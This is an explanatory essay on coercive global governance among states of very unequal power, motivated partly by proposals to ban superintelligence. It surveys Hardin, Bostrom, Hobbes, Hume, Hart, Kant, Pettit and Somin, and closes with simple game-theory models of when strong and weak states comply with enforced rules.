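# Coercive Global Governance Among States of Very Unequal Power

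## What coercive global governance is and why unequal power is a problem for it

Coercive global governance means arrangements that can force states to follow a rule through sanctions, seizure of goods or military action. Most international agreements lack such enforcement. States choose whether to sign, usually keep the right to leave, and face complaints more often than penalties when they cheat.

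The idea of backing global governance with force is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006), the French writer Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed in 1713 that Europe's sovereigns set up a permanent congress to settle their disputes and "arm and take the offensive" together against any member that defied it. The atomic bomb briefly revived such plans. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, reports that serious talk of a world authority had largely stopped by the 1950s, after the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed and the Cold War set in. AI has now brought the idea back. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls for strict enforcement of any international ban on the most advanced AI, because some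 governments might not see the danger and might keep working towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all mental tasks.

Coercive global governance can be much narrower than a world government, which would put all of humankind under one political authority. It might cover a single weapon or technology and leave everything else to states. But someone has to enforce the rules, and the obvious candidates are the states that are already strongest. Critics conclude that a system meant to bind everyone would turn into rule by the strongest states.

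### Mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon

The case for coercion often starts from *The Tragedy of the Commons* by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), which imagines a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole profit from it but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so he always gains by adding another. The same is true for every other herdsman, and together they ruin the pasture.

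Hardin thought appeals to conscience were useless here, just as asking bank robbers to be responsible would not stop them. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by a majority of the people affected. Taxes were one of his models. Few people enjoy them, but most accept that they must be compulsory, because a voluntary tax would reward those who don't pay.

Each half of the phrase sets its own condition. Coercion is mutual only if somebody can force every party to keep the rule, including the enforcer, and agreement is mutual only if the people who will live under the rule had a real say in adopting it. An arrangement can easily meet one condition without the other. Two hostile states that threaten to bomb each other's weapons plants coerce each other without having agreed on anything. A treaty that every state has signed, but that the signatories enforce only on the small ones,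 has agreement without mutual coercion.

Mutual coercion is easy to achieve inside a country because no herdsman can outfight the police and the tax collector also pays tax. Hardin could take these conditions for granted, but nobody can among states. It is even unclear what would count as a majority. Most governments could vote for a rule and still be unable to make one large state obey it, while a majority weighted by power might consist of only two or three states.

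Another of Hardin's examples fits states better than the pasture does. A factory owner whose land runs to the middle of a stream has trouble seeing why he should not muddy the water that flows past his door. The people downstream cannot muddy his water in return, so he has no selfish reason to agree to a rule, and they cannot impose one on their own.

### Why one violator seems to make consent too weak

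A shared pasture can survive one greedy herdsman, but some dangers would be disastrous even if only a few people misbehaved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom bases an argument for coercion on such dangers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Every ball so far has been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey, but the urn may contain a black one, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Making an atomic bomb turned out to require kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium. If it had required only glass, metal and a battery, a small fraction of people would have used such bombs and kept destroying cities.

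Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things;
- no reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake;
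- people and governments have a wide range of motives, mostly self-interested and in a few cases murderous.

He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's population or cuts world GDP by more than half for over a decade.

Better policing of citizens would, at least in principle, deal with the homemade bomb. It would do nothing about another of his scenarios, "safe first strike", in which technology lets whichever nuclear power attacks first wipe out the other's arsenal. Each government then has a reason to strike before its rival does.

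Bostrom's argument conflicts most with state sovereignty when a biological technology is so powerful that one malicious use could start a pandemic and kill billions. Every state would have to monitor its laboratories and citizens almost perfectly, and a single state that refused would leave everyone exposed. Bostrom portrays such a state sympathetically, as perhaps a well-run country whose constitution protects privacy.

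Consent looks inadequate when many states must all keep a rule. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations had an independent 99 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all of them did would be about 14 per cent. If only ten states were capable of the dangerous act, the chance would be about 90 per cent. Real governments watch and copy one another, so their choices are not independent, but the number of capable states still matters a great deal. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, similarly argues that coordination gets harder as AI development spreads to more places.

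Governing by consent can also fail because agreement takes too long. Bostrom notes that holdouts and domestic opposition can stall an agreement for decades, and that a new danger may require action sooner. His main example is nuclear disarmament. Both superpowers accepted that the risk of annihilation was real, yet years of effort produced only limited cuts.

Some people who fear superintelligence think little force would be needed to prevent it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to build it as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could trust the others to do the same. Rational states that saw this and could check on one another would hardly need enforcement. That is plausible for governments that agree, but it doesn't cover a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated or trusts its own engineers to control what they build. The one-violator argument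 is entirely about such exceptions. *The Closing Window* therefore predicts that a workable regime will require credible deterrence, possibly including military force in extreme cases. It also argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI programmes would probably be worried enough to enforce the rule on others.

Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody could reasonably be confident that it is false. He acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the drawbacks of strong global governance. His most important concession is that, as far as the vulnerable-world argument goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everybody else in an emergency. The argument therefore supports effective coercion even without the mutuality that Hardin's formula requires.

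### The objection from unequal power

The objection picks up at exactly that gap. In steps, it runs as follows.

1. Enforcing a rule on a state that wants to break it takes superior force, or at least the power to make the breach cost more than it gains.
2. Only a few states have power on that scale.
3. Nobody can enforce the rule on those few.
4. In practice, then, the rule binds only the rest.
5. The few decide when to enforce it, against whom and how hard. Nobody can make them pay for abusing that position, so the rule comes to serve them.

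Unequal power is also a problem for a world body, because a body with no troops of its own must borrow them from its members, and only strong members have enough to lend against a serious opponent. The UN Charter envisaged agreements under which member states would make armed forces available to the Security Council, but *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a study of AI and international law, points out that members have never concluded one. Some current proposals accept this dependence on strong members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a full draft treaty, makes the United States and China the initial members of its governing council, on the ground that decision-making power "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities".

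Nobody can police the great powers, which are too strong for most other states to coerce, alone or in small groups. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* quotes the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt, who regards "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers" as the "key problem" for any loose system of global governance. Immanuel Kant voiced an older fear of world government when he warned of a "soulless despotism", a central authority too strong for everyone. In a loose system, the authority is instead too weak to control a handful of its members, and those same members run it.

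Part of the complaint is that it is unjust for some states to live under rules that others can ignore. A serious reply in defense of coercion is that this injustice may be worth accepting. Bostrom observes that people who value living in a sovereign state could reasonably prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

The practical complaint is harder to answer. If a single violator can cause the catastrophe, exempting the strongest states exempts those most likely to be able to cause it. *The Closing Window* describes the United States and China as both the primary actors in AI development and the dominant geopolitical powers. A ban that exempted these two states would do little to prevent the catastrophe.

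Some steps in this argument are weaker than others, however. Enforcers may not need superior force if they can withhold something the violator needs, such as trade or a key component. The strongest states may be able to check one another even if nobody else can check them. They may also comply without being forced. A great power that fears the same catastrophe has its own reason to obey, and it may even practice self-binding, which means accepting limits it could not escape without harming its own interests. Whether strong states do this, and for how long, is largely an empirical question.

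### Coercion, domination and binding decisions

The objection depends on the difference between coercion and domination, which are easily confused. Maximilian Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines coercion as the "use of force or threats to control a person's actions". The philosopher Robert Nozick gave a stricter account in 1969, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* sets out. On his account, one party coerces another only if it credibly threatens to make some action less attractive and the other refrains, partly because of the threat. By that test, sanctions on a state that doesn't change its behaviour are a failed attempt at coercion. The broader sense is more useful for dealings between states. In this sense, coercion is getting someone to act by threatening or using measures such as sanctions, seizure or force. None of these definitions makes coercion wrong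 in itself, and few philosophers think it is always unjustified, since no society seems able to do without some of it.

Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses that power. Philosophers disagree about the details, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports broad agreement that a person can be dominated while nobody is actively interfering.

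Suppose a small state and a large neighbour fish the same waters under a quota that both had a say in setting. A court fines the small state for overfishing and collects the fine. It could fine the neighbour on the same terms and collect from it too. The small state has been coerced, but nobody has unchecked power over it. Now suppose there is no court or quota, and the neighbour has a navy that could close the small state's only port whenever it chose. The neighbour then dominates the small state without coercing it. It keeps the navy in harbour and makes no threats, but the small state's ministers still call its embassy before they change a tariff.

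The number of sanctions and interventions is a poor measure of domination. When both are rare, the members may respect the rules, or the weaker ones may have learned not to test them.

A supranational body is an institution whose decisions legally bind states even when they disagree. The European Union is the usual example. Such a body can bind states on some matters but not others. EU members kept decisions about security and defence for themselves, so the Union could not prevent Britain, then a member, from taking part in the Iraq war.

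### Who enforces on whom, and what counts as working

Evidence about enforcement comes from very different situations, and a finding from one may not apply to another. When strong states enforce a rule on weak ones, they usually have the means, so the main questions are whether they use them fairly and whether they follow the rule themselves. When strong states enforce a rule on each other, none has superior force. Each can only impose losses on a state that breaks the rule, while taking some losses itself, and the result looks more like deterrence than policing. When weak states enforce a rule on strong ones, they need to act in large numbers or have something the strong state cannot get elsewhere. The objection is that this hardly ever succeeds.

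One agreement can involve all of these at once. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from advancing towards superintelligence, and each would also try independently to verify the other's compliance. Success in stopping small states would be weak evidence of whether the two countries could hold each other to the treaty, and even weaker evidence of what a third country could do if both broke it.

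A state's power also depends on the issue. The same draft says the council may later admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". A small country with a weak army would have such leverage if it were the only one able to make a machine that AI development required.

Such a system can be said to work if it contains the risk, if it lasts, or if it leaves the states it binds free from domination. Bostrom's dominant superpower might contain the risk very well while dominating everyone. A purely voluntary treaty might avoid domination but do nothing to contain the risk. An institution can also keep its meetings and budget long after its members have stopped obeying it. Containment is the hardest of the three to observe, because a catastrophe that doesn't happen might not have happened without the system either.

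How long an arrangement has to last depends on the danger. Bostrom describes vulnerabilities as opening when somebody discovers a dangerous technique and closing when protection against it becomes affordable. If protection arrives in fifteen years, a treaty that collapses after twenty has lasted long enough. If protection never arrives, the arrangement has to last indefinitely, and its durability also becomes a risk. Bostrom warns that if a world government fell under the control of a sufficiently bad ideology or interest group, it might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way.

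## Philosophical arguments on law and force among unequals

Several philosophers have held that rules can bind people only if they are roughly equal in strength. If the same is true of states, a superpower and a small country cannot bind each other, however well a treaty is designed. But these philosophers meant different things by the claim, and only some versions of it count against coercive global governance.

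### Hobbes on the equal power to kill

Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), thought people were more equal than they look, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by plotting in secret or by joining others who face the same danger, so nobody can feel safe. Two people who want the same thing become enemies, and the most reasonable defence is "anticipation", overpowering possible attackers before they can strike. Without a common power to keep them in awe, people live in a condition of war, in which everybody knows that others are ready to fight even when no one is fighting.

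The way out is for each person to give up the right to do whatever he likes, provided the others do too. Anyone who did it alone would "expose himself to prey". Promises alone are too weak, because nothing is easier to break than a man's word, and only fear of the consequences makes people keep it. So people need a sovereign who can punish.

Hobbes uses equality to explain why people need a sovereign. Equality doesn't explain how the sovereign binds them, since he is far stronger than any subject and, for Hobbes, does not have to obey his own laws. Later in the book, Hobbes adds that a man of irresistible power would have had no reason not to rule everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes is therefore an awkward ally for people who say that law requires equality, because he shows how coercion can be mutual among subjects but gives up on making it mutual between subjects and their enforcer.

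Hobbes thinks equality matters to agreement. He says that even if nature had made people unequal, they should make peace on equal terms, because people who think themselves equal will accept nothing less. Governments are at least as proud as individuals, so the argument applies to them too.

Hobbes never proposed a sovereign over states. He wrote that kings stand "in the state and posture of gladiators", with guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries, but that they protect their subjects' industry, so the standoff does not cause the misery that individuals would suffer without a government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on world government, he also considered leagues between states lawful, and profitable "for the time they last". Jean-Jacques Rousseau was less comfortable with this arrangement. He thought people had taken precautions against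 private wars "only to kindle national wars a thousand times more terrible". Hobbes's reassurance assumes that most subjects can get on with their lives despite the standoff, which becomes less plausible as weapons become more powerful.

### Whether states resemble Hobbes's individuals

Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, argued in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) that states can live without a government far better than people can. He was attacking the "domestic analogy", the common argument that states need a police force because citizens do. A person has to sleep, sometimes falls ill and can die from a single blow, whereas a state can keep watch all night and conquering it usually takes a long campaign. States are also unequally vulnerable, since great powers have always threatened small ones much more than small ones have threatened them. Hobbes's individuals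 found anarchy unbearable because anybody could kill anybody, and states mostly lack this problem.

Charles Beitz, an American political theorist, criticised the analogy more systematically in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that world politics would resemble Hobbes's state of nature only if states were the actors that matter, had roughly equal power, could run their internal affairs independently of one another, and could not reliably expect others to follow rules without a superior to enforce them. He thought none of these conditions held. He was arguing against sceptics who say that states have no moral duties to each other because nobody stands above them.

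Bull and Beitz therefore weaken both the argument that the need for national governments directly implies the need for a world government and the argument that agreements between states are empty without one. Their point about unequal power is less reassuring for small states. Bull thought gross inequality helped to keep order because in many disputes the weaker side knows it would lose and gives way, but even if that is order, it is hard to call it mutual.

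Bull also saw that if nuclear weapons spread to many small states, the weakest might after all have strength enough to kill the strongest. This matters for the one-violator argument because a minor state that can cause a catastrophe is no longer weak in the sense that concerned Hobbes, and great powers have a selfish reason to want its agreement. But such a state would still be a poor enforcer. A government able to start a pandemic could threaten ruin, yet it would struggle to make a superpower open a particular laboratory to inspectors.

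### Hume on creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist or, even under the worst provocation, "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He argued that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us at all. They could own nothing that we wanted: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

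This follows from Hume's view that justice consists of rules, chiefly about property and promises, that are good only because they are useful. He tests the view on extreme cases. For example, if everything were as plentiful as air, nobody would bother with property, and after a shipwreck, people may grab whatever will keep them alive. Where one side has absolute command, he says, using that power brings no inconvenience, so rules against using it are useless. On this view, as the essay *Hume on Resentment* summarizes it, people owe justice only within a society of more-or-less equals, who count as equals if they can make others feel their resentment.

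The rules that Hume treats as useless would be extremely useful to the weak creatures. His general theory appeals to the good of the public, but in this passage he seems to count only the convenience of the strong. Many later philosophers have refused to follow him. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argues that theories which tie justice to rough equality fail both people with severe disabilities and the poorer nations.

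Few states fit Hume's description of creatures incapable of all resistance. A small country can close a port to a fleet, fight a guerrilla war or give a base to a rival. Hume himself warns that the superiority of Europeans over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" as people have with animals, and that Europeans threw off justice and even humanity. In Thucydides's history, the Athenians demanded the surrender of the island of Melos without relying on any such theory. Hume also remarks that men, if united, are strong enough to tyrannize women in every country, yet women commonly "break the confederacy" and share in the rights of society, which he attributes to charm. Small states have other means, but they too have long tried to divide the strong.

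In the next section of the *Enquiry*, Hume argues that justice between nations is useful but less necessary than justice between individuals, because nations can survive without one another and individuals cannot. The obligation is correspondingly weaker. He also expects the boundaries of justice to widen as societies have more to do with each other. By his reasoning, a catastrophe that nations could avoid only by cooperating would strengthen the obligations between them, but only for nations whose cooperation was needed. A country with no laboratories worth inspecting would therefore gain little from this change.

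### Hart on when sanctions work

In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart makes a claim that sounds like Hume's but addresses a different question. He asks which rules any group of people must have to survive, given some obvious facts about human beings. One of these facts is "approximate equality", meaning that no individual is powerful enough to dominate the others for long without help, since even the strongest must sleep. This gives everyone a reason to accept a system of mutual forbearance.

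Equality also determines whether punishment will work. Hart points out that nobody could coerce the unwilling unless enough people cooperated willingly. Among near-equals, the people who support the law can nearly always overpower those who break it, so sanctions take little effort and are fairly safe. If some members were vastly stronger than the rest, sanctions against them might fail, and attempting them could be as dangerous as the original offence. Hart expected the weak in such a world to submit to strong protectors on the best terms they could get. The protectors would keep an uneasy peace and might accept rules on matters they did not care to fight over. He thought the history of international relations looked much like this.

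Unequal power can make rules much harder to enforce by force. In a town of 1,000 equally strong people, 50 of them thieves, the honest outnumber the thieves by nineteen to one. Suppose instead that there are ten states, of which the strongest has 40 per cent of all military power, the second has 20 per cent and the other eight have 5 per cent each. If the strongest breaks a rule, all the others together outweigh it by only three to two. If the second state stays out, the two sides are equal, and a war between them would be a very poor way to enforce the rule.

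Hart returned to the subject in his next chapter, which, according to Lesser (2014) in *H.L.A. Hart on International Law*, concludes that international law is genuine law, though it differs from domestic law in important respects. Hart argued that sanctions between states are both less necessary and more dangerous than sanctions between people. They are less necessary because a state cannot attack in secret as a burglar can, and because starting a war is risky even for the strongest power. They are more dangerous because nobody can be sure that the states on the side of order will be stronger than those tempted to break it. Without a police force, states have usually relied on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* calls "self-help", in which each state takes its own measures to enforce its rights, an option that is more useful to states with strong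 militaries.

Hume's argument is about whether the strong owe the weak any justice, while Hart's is about whether anyone can safely punish the strong. Someone who accepts Hart's point but rejects Hume's can hold that a great power wrongs a small neighbour by mistreating it, even though nobody can do much about it. If Hume is right, a treaty that imposed rules only on the powerless would not be unjust to them, though it might be unkind. If Hart is right, the problem is one of risk and relative strength, which alliances, trade and technology can change. Hart left open whether nuclear weapons, once available to all, would even out the balance of power and make something closer to criminal law possible.

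### How domestic law binds unequal people

Citizens are roughly equal in their ability to kill each other, but very unequal in most other ways. A billionaire and a cleaner live under the same criminal code. Rich people escape punishment more often than poor ones, but nobody concludes from this that law among citizens is impossible.

Much of a billionaire's power comes from the legal system. Her shares, deeds and bank balances have value because courts and officials recognize them, and a judge can freeze her accounts. Without the people who work for her, she is about as strong as her cleaner. A great power's army does not depend in this way on any international court. International law therefore has to deal with inequality that existed before it, unlike domestic law, which largely creates the kind of inequality it constrains. Where a state's power does depend on shared systems, such as payment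 networks or foreign suppliers, other states have something closer to the judge's power to freeze an account.

It is harder to explain why a government obeys the law than why a citizen does, because the government has more force than anyone else in the country. In *The concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart* (2010), Mehrdad Payandeh criticizes Hart for comparing international law mainly with private and criminal law, since the contrast becomes less convincing once constitutional law is considered. No stronger army can force a president to comply with a supreme court ruling. A president who complies does so partly because soldiers, officials and voters would otherwise stop cooperating.

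Domestic law is the best counterexample to the claim that only a stronger party can bind a strong one. A government's strength consists of many people's obedience, which they can withhold. The same is true of a great power, so a treaty may constrain it from inside, through its own courts, officials and voters. G. John Ikenberry has made a related case about leading states that restrain themselves through institutions. But soldiers who would refuse to fire on their fellow citizens may have no qualms about breaking a promise to foreigners. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr doubted for a similar reason that a world government could create the community it would need to survive. Domestic law also suggests that binding a strong party in this way takes a good deal of loyalty to the rules, and there is much less of that loyalty between countries than within them.

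### Kant's league and his world republic

If law needs a central authority as well as loyalty, one answer is to build the authority and hope that loyalty grows. Immanuel Kant found this both attractive and alarming. In a 1784 essay, he predicted that wars would eventually drive states into a great federation, in which even the smallest would owe its security to "a united power and the law-governed decisions of a united will". He seems to have meant a federation that could enforce its decisions.

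In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) Kant recommended a league that would protect each member's freedom without acquiring "any power like that of a state". He feared that a world state would be a "soulless despotism" and would finally collapse into anarchy, because he thought laws lose their force as a government extends its range. He also objected on principle to forcing states into a wider legal constitution. People in a lawless condition may force one another to form a state, he argued, but states already have legal constitutions of their own, so other states have no such right over them.

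Yet in the same work Kant says that reason requires an international state that would grow to include all the peoples of the earth. He accepted the league because the "positive idea of a world republic cannot be realized" as things stood. Scholars still disagree about how much he wanted the republic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry treats the republic as his ultimate ideal and cites Jürgen Habermas, who sees the league as "a transitional stage en route to a world republic". In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls followed Kant's warnings and rejected world government altogether.

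Kant most feared a world state in which one state absorbs the others, and recognizing this resolves part of the disagreement. He preferred separate states to their merger under "a single power which has overruled the rest". Such a merger is very different from a republic that free states have joined. His warning would clearly apply to Bostrom's dominant superpower, which imposes a solution on everyone in an emergency, but it might not apply to a body whose strongest members had to obey the same rules as the others.

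Even if the plan for such a body is fair, founding it can take an unfair amount of force. Rousseau admired the Abbé de Saint-Pierre's plan for a European federation but thought only a revolution could bring it about, because princes would never agree to it. He feared that founding the federation might do more harm at once than it would prevent "for ages".

### When a hierarchy does not dominate

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way to judge arrangements that fall short of Kant's republic. He is the best-known modern defender of republican freedom, an idea with roots in ancient Rome. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that freedom consists in not being dominated, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. In his view, a law can interfere with people without dominating them if they share control over it.

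Pettit later gave an example that fits treaties fairly well. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice. That evening he asks for the key and the friend refuses. The friend is interfering, but on the man's own instructions, so he is not dominating the man. If the friend kept the key for good, or used it to decide whom the man could invite to dinner, he would be dominating him.

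Hume's passage about the weak creatures reads like a description of domination in this sense. The creatures hold what they have by permission, and only compassion restrains their masters. Hume infers that justice does not apply between the two groups, whereas a republican would say that these conditions make the relationship unjust.

Alexander Lanoszka (2013), in *Beyond consent and coercion*, applies the idea of domination to relations between strong and weak states. He thinks scholars are wrong to classify these relations by how much consent or coercion they contain. A dominating power can assert its supremacy whenever it likes, and its subordinates cannot choose to leave peacefully. In a hierarchy without domination, the leading state has something like a power of attorney. It may even use coercion if this serves a goal the members have agreed on. Each subordinate can end the arrangement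 by withdrawing or letting it expire.

Lanoszka applies this test to Soviet relations with Central and Eastern Europe and American relations with Western Europe during the Cold War. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, Soviet troops crushed its government within days. France, by contrast, could say no to the United States despite American power. In 1966 it left NATO's integrated military command and asked allied forces to leave its territory, and they did.

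Whether members can leave is a good test of an alliance. The test is much harder to apply to a rule that a single violator can defeat, because a state that leaves and builds the forbidden thing has done what the rule exists to prevent. The freedom to leave would keep the hierarchy from dominating its members, but the enforcers could not safely allow it, and better drafting will not resolve that conflict.

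A treaty could allow exit in ways that partly preserve its protection. Pettit's cupboard example suggests a notice period, which would let a state leave but give the others time to react. Lanoszka also counts expiry as a form of exit, so a treaty could lapse after ten years unless its members renewed it. Either approach would weaken the protection at a predictable time. Alternatively, a treaty could rule out exit and rely on its members' control over the rules. Citizens cannot resign from the criminal law, and most republicans don't think that this alone makes them slaves, as long as they have an effective say in the law and can challenge its application. A global rule without exit would need to give small states at least the same say and ability to challenge it.

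A formal right to leave may also be of little use to a country that depends on the enforcer for trade or protection. The right can even worsen inequality. If a superpower's departure would wreck the arrangement but a small member's would have little effect, the superpower can threaten to leave to get its way on other issues.

### The republican case for a global state and Somin's reply

Some republicans, including José Luis Martí in *A Global Republic to Prevent Global Domination* (2010), think weak states will never have a secure say without a government above the strong ones. Republicans hold that a poor man is not free if his safety depends on a powerful neighbour's goodwill, so he needs public institutions that can restrain the neighbour. On this view, a weak state beside a strong one is in the same position. Treaties and courtesy leave the strong state free to change its mind, and only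 a common authority can prevent that. Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni, in *What is a Free State?*, give a further reason to look beyond relations between neighbours, arguing that globalization creates its own forms of unchecked power. They also argue that the idea of non-domination helps to explain how domestic, international and global injustice are connected.

In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit himself assumes that separate states will persist, and he looks to international bodies and to weaker states acting together rather than to a global state. He also distinguishes domination by private parties from domination by governments, which helps explain the problem with Martí's solution. A global state could stop strong countries from dominating weak ones, but it would itself be the strongest power on earth. Martí's argument works only if the global state's subjects can control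 it, and strong countries would probably start with more influence over it than weak ones.

The American legal scholar Ilya Somin, in an essay for the Cato Institute, thinks world government is a bad gamble. He is not a nationalist and favours a strong presumption of open borders, but he objects that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet", because they would have nowhere else to go. An individual vote almost never decides an election, whereas a person who emigrates does choose a different government and so has good reason to learn about it first. He also argues that competition would suffer, since governments now have to compete for workers and investment and can copy one another's successes.

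Somin worries most about a global dictatorship, because no free society would remain outside it. Rivals defeated Nazi Germany, and the example of freer societies helped to bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A global dictatorship would face neither threat. Somin illustrates the risk with a world government that has a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, which he says adds up to 37 per cent over a century. If the risk is the same every year, however, 37 per cent is roughly the chance of avoiding dictatorship for the whole century, and the chance of falling into one is about 63 per cent. The correction strengthens his case, although the 1 per cent is only an assumption.

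Somin concedes that a federal constitution might limit the central power, though he thinks crises tend to erode such limits. He also admits that a world state might open internal borders and give people more places to move to. Republicans could add that many of the world's poor already have no real option of exit, because richer countries do not let them in.

Somin is concerned mostly with the ability of people to exit, whereas Lanoszka is concerned with exit by states. An authority over a single technology would leave migration, taxes and nearly all competition between governments alone, so most of Somin's argument does not apply to it. He does extend his warning to strong forms of global governance, because he thinks they may become a world state in all but name. That risk is a reason to monitor how such a body's powers grow, and perhaps to require it to seek their renewal every few years.

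His alternative is cooperation among a few major powers. He points to the Montreal Protocol, which curbed the pollution that damages the ozone layer, and says that the largest emitters could do much about climate change even if other countries did nothing. This works when the damage depends on total pollution, because the cuts still help if a few countries cheat, but it does not answer the argument about dangers that a single violator could cause.

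## Models of when a strong state obeys rules it enforces

Although Hart feared that punishing a strong state could be as dangerous as the violation itself, a punishment can work without overpowering the state. The state only has to lose more from the punishment than it gains from the violation, and game theory offers a simple way to calculate how much that is.

### The compliance condition

The usual starting point is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player gains by cheating in any one round, but cheating can leave that player worse off in later rounds. Stone, Slantchev and London, in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, note that theories of international cooperation borrow important ideas from it.

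Suppose a state gains g, once, by breaking a rule. The others notice, and from the next period on they make it lose L in every period, perhaps by closing their markets to it. The state cares less about the future than about the present, so it counts a loss in the next period at a fraction δ of its size, a loss in the period after that at δ², and so on. The whole punishment, seen from the moment of cheating, comes to

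S = δL + δ²L + δ³L + …

Multiplying every term by δ gives the same series without its first term, so S − δS = δL, and S = δL/(1 − δ). The state keeps the rule if

g ≤ δL/(1 − δ).

Suppose the gain from cheating, g, is 10 and the discount factor, δ, is 0.9. A punishment that takes L from a state in every later period then amounts to a total loss of nine times L. A weak state that depends on the others might lose 5 a period, or 45 in all, so it complies. A strong state might lose only 0.5 a period, or 4.5 in all, so it cheats. The two states have signed the same treaty, would gain the same from cheating and are equally patient, so they differ only in how much the others can hurt them. A state complies if it would lose more than about 1.1 a period.

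If the strong state were more patient, with a δ of 0.96, the same loss of 0.5 would add up to 12 and it would comply. Imperfect verification matters less for the weak state than one might expect, since even a one in four chance of being caught would give it an expected loss of about 11. At its original δ, the strong state would not comply even if detection were certain.

The model assumes that the violator can still be punished afterwards. After Bostrom's "safe first strike", the victim cannot retaliate, so L drops to almost nothing for strong and weak states alike. The threat of later punishment cannot deter such a violation, so other states have to prevent it.

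### Using the same power to extract payments

An enforcer that can impose a loss of 5 a period for breaking a rule can threaten the same loss to get other things. It might demand money, military bases or votes every period, and impose the loss in any period when the weak state refuses. The weak state is better off complying as long as it loses less than 5 a period by doing so.

That threat is credible only if the strong state would rather carry it out than back down. Punishing usually has a cost, such as lost trade. If one period of punishment would make the weak state start paying again, while backing down would end the payments for good, a strong state collecting 5 a period would accept a cost of up to 45 to punish. If the weak state would hold out regardless, the threat is credible only when punishing is costless or profitable for the strong state. The weak state also has no reason to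 pay unless it expects payment to prevent punishment.

Extortion can undermine the rule. Suppose the weak state already pays 4 a period, and that if it breaks the rule it will stop paying and suffer the full loss of 5. By breaking the rule it then loses only 1 a period more than by obeying, or 9 in all, which is less than the gain of 10, so it cheats. The most the enforcer can charge without provoking this is about 3.9 a period, unless it can threaten a harsher punishment. An enforcer that cares about the rule therefore has a reason to moderate its demands, though 3.9 is still most of the full loss of 5. Even an enforcer that never demands payment dominates the weak state.

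### Who can outweigh whom

How much a violator loses depends on which states join in punishing it. Suppose the military power of all states adds up to 100, and compare three ways of dividing it.

| Division of power | Violator | Power of all the other states | Their power if the strongest of them stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten states of 10 | Any state | 90 | 80 |
| One state of 60, four of 10 | A small state | 90 | 30 |
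| One state of 60, four of 10 | The large state | 40 | 30 |
| Two states of 40, two of 10 | A small state | 90 | 50 |
| Two states of 40, two of 10 | A large state | 60 | 20 |

Among ten equally powerful states, the others can overpower any violator, even if one of them refuses to help. If one state has 60 percent of total power, the others cannot overpower it even if they all unite. If two states have 40 percent each, the small states can overpower one only with the other's help. The two large states can therefore agree to exempt each other, which lets them break the rule and still jointly enforce it on the small states. Critics have accused the Cold War superpowers of this kind of bargain over nuclear weapons.

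Such a bargain is attractive only if each large state gains more from its own cheating than it loses from the other's. That may well be true of tariffs or fishing. But if cheating could destroy both states, and both governments believe it could, each has a strong reason to refuse the bargain.

Inis Claude, an American scholar of international organization, reached a similar conclusion about collective security, in which all members promise to act together against any member that attacks another. Charron writes in *Expanding the UN's Collective Security System* that Claude placed it midway between anarchy and world government, and thought its potential was greatest just after the First World War, when power was spread across many states. A superpower can obstruct the system simply by being potentially stronger than all the other states combined. Mumulla Naidu, whose list of requirements Charron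 also draws on, wanted the response to be automatic and the same whoever the aggressor was. Ten equal states could respond that way, but with two states of 40, the response depends on who the aggressor is and what the other large state thinks of it.

Naidu's remedy was universal disarmament, or at least arms control. If the state with a strength of 60 cut its forces to 20, the four small states would together be twice as strong. But disarmament was supposed to make it possible to compel the strongest state, and someone would first have to get that state to disarm.

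The table shows only who would probably win a war, so it makes weak states look more helpless than they are. If the large state would lose 0.5 a period for each of the four small states that refused to trade with it, any three refusing together would make it lose 1.5 a period, or 13.5 in all. It would then comply with a rule that it could gain 10 by breaking. Keeping the three together is hard, because each would rather leave the punishing to the others, and the large state can retaliate against all of them while offering to spare whichever gives up first.

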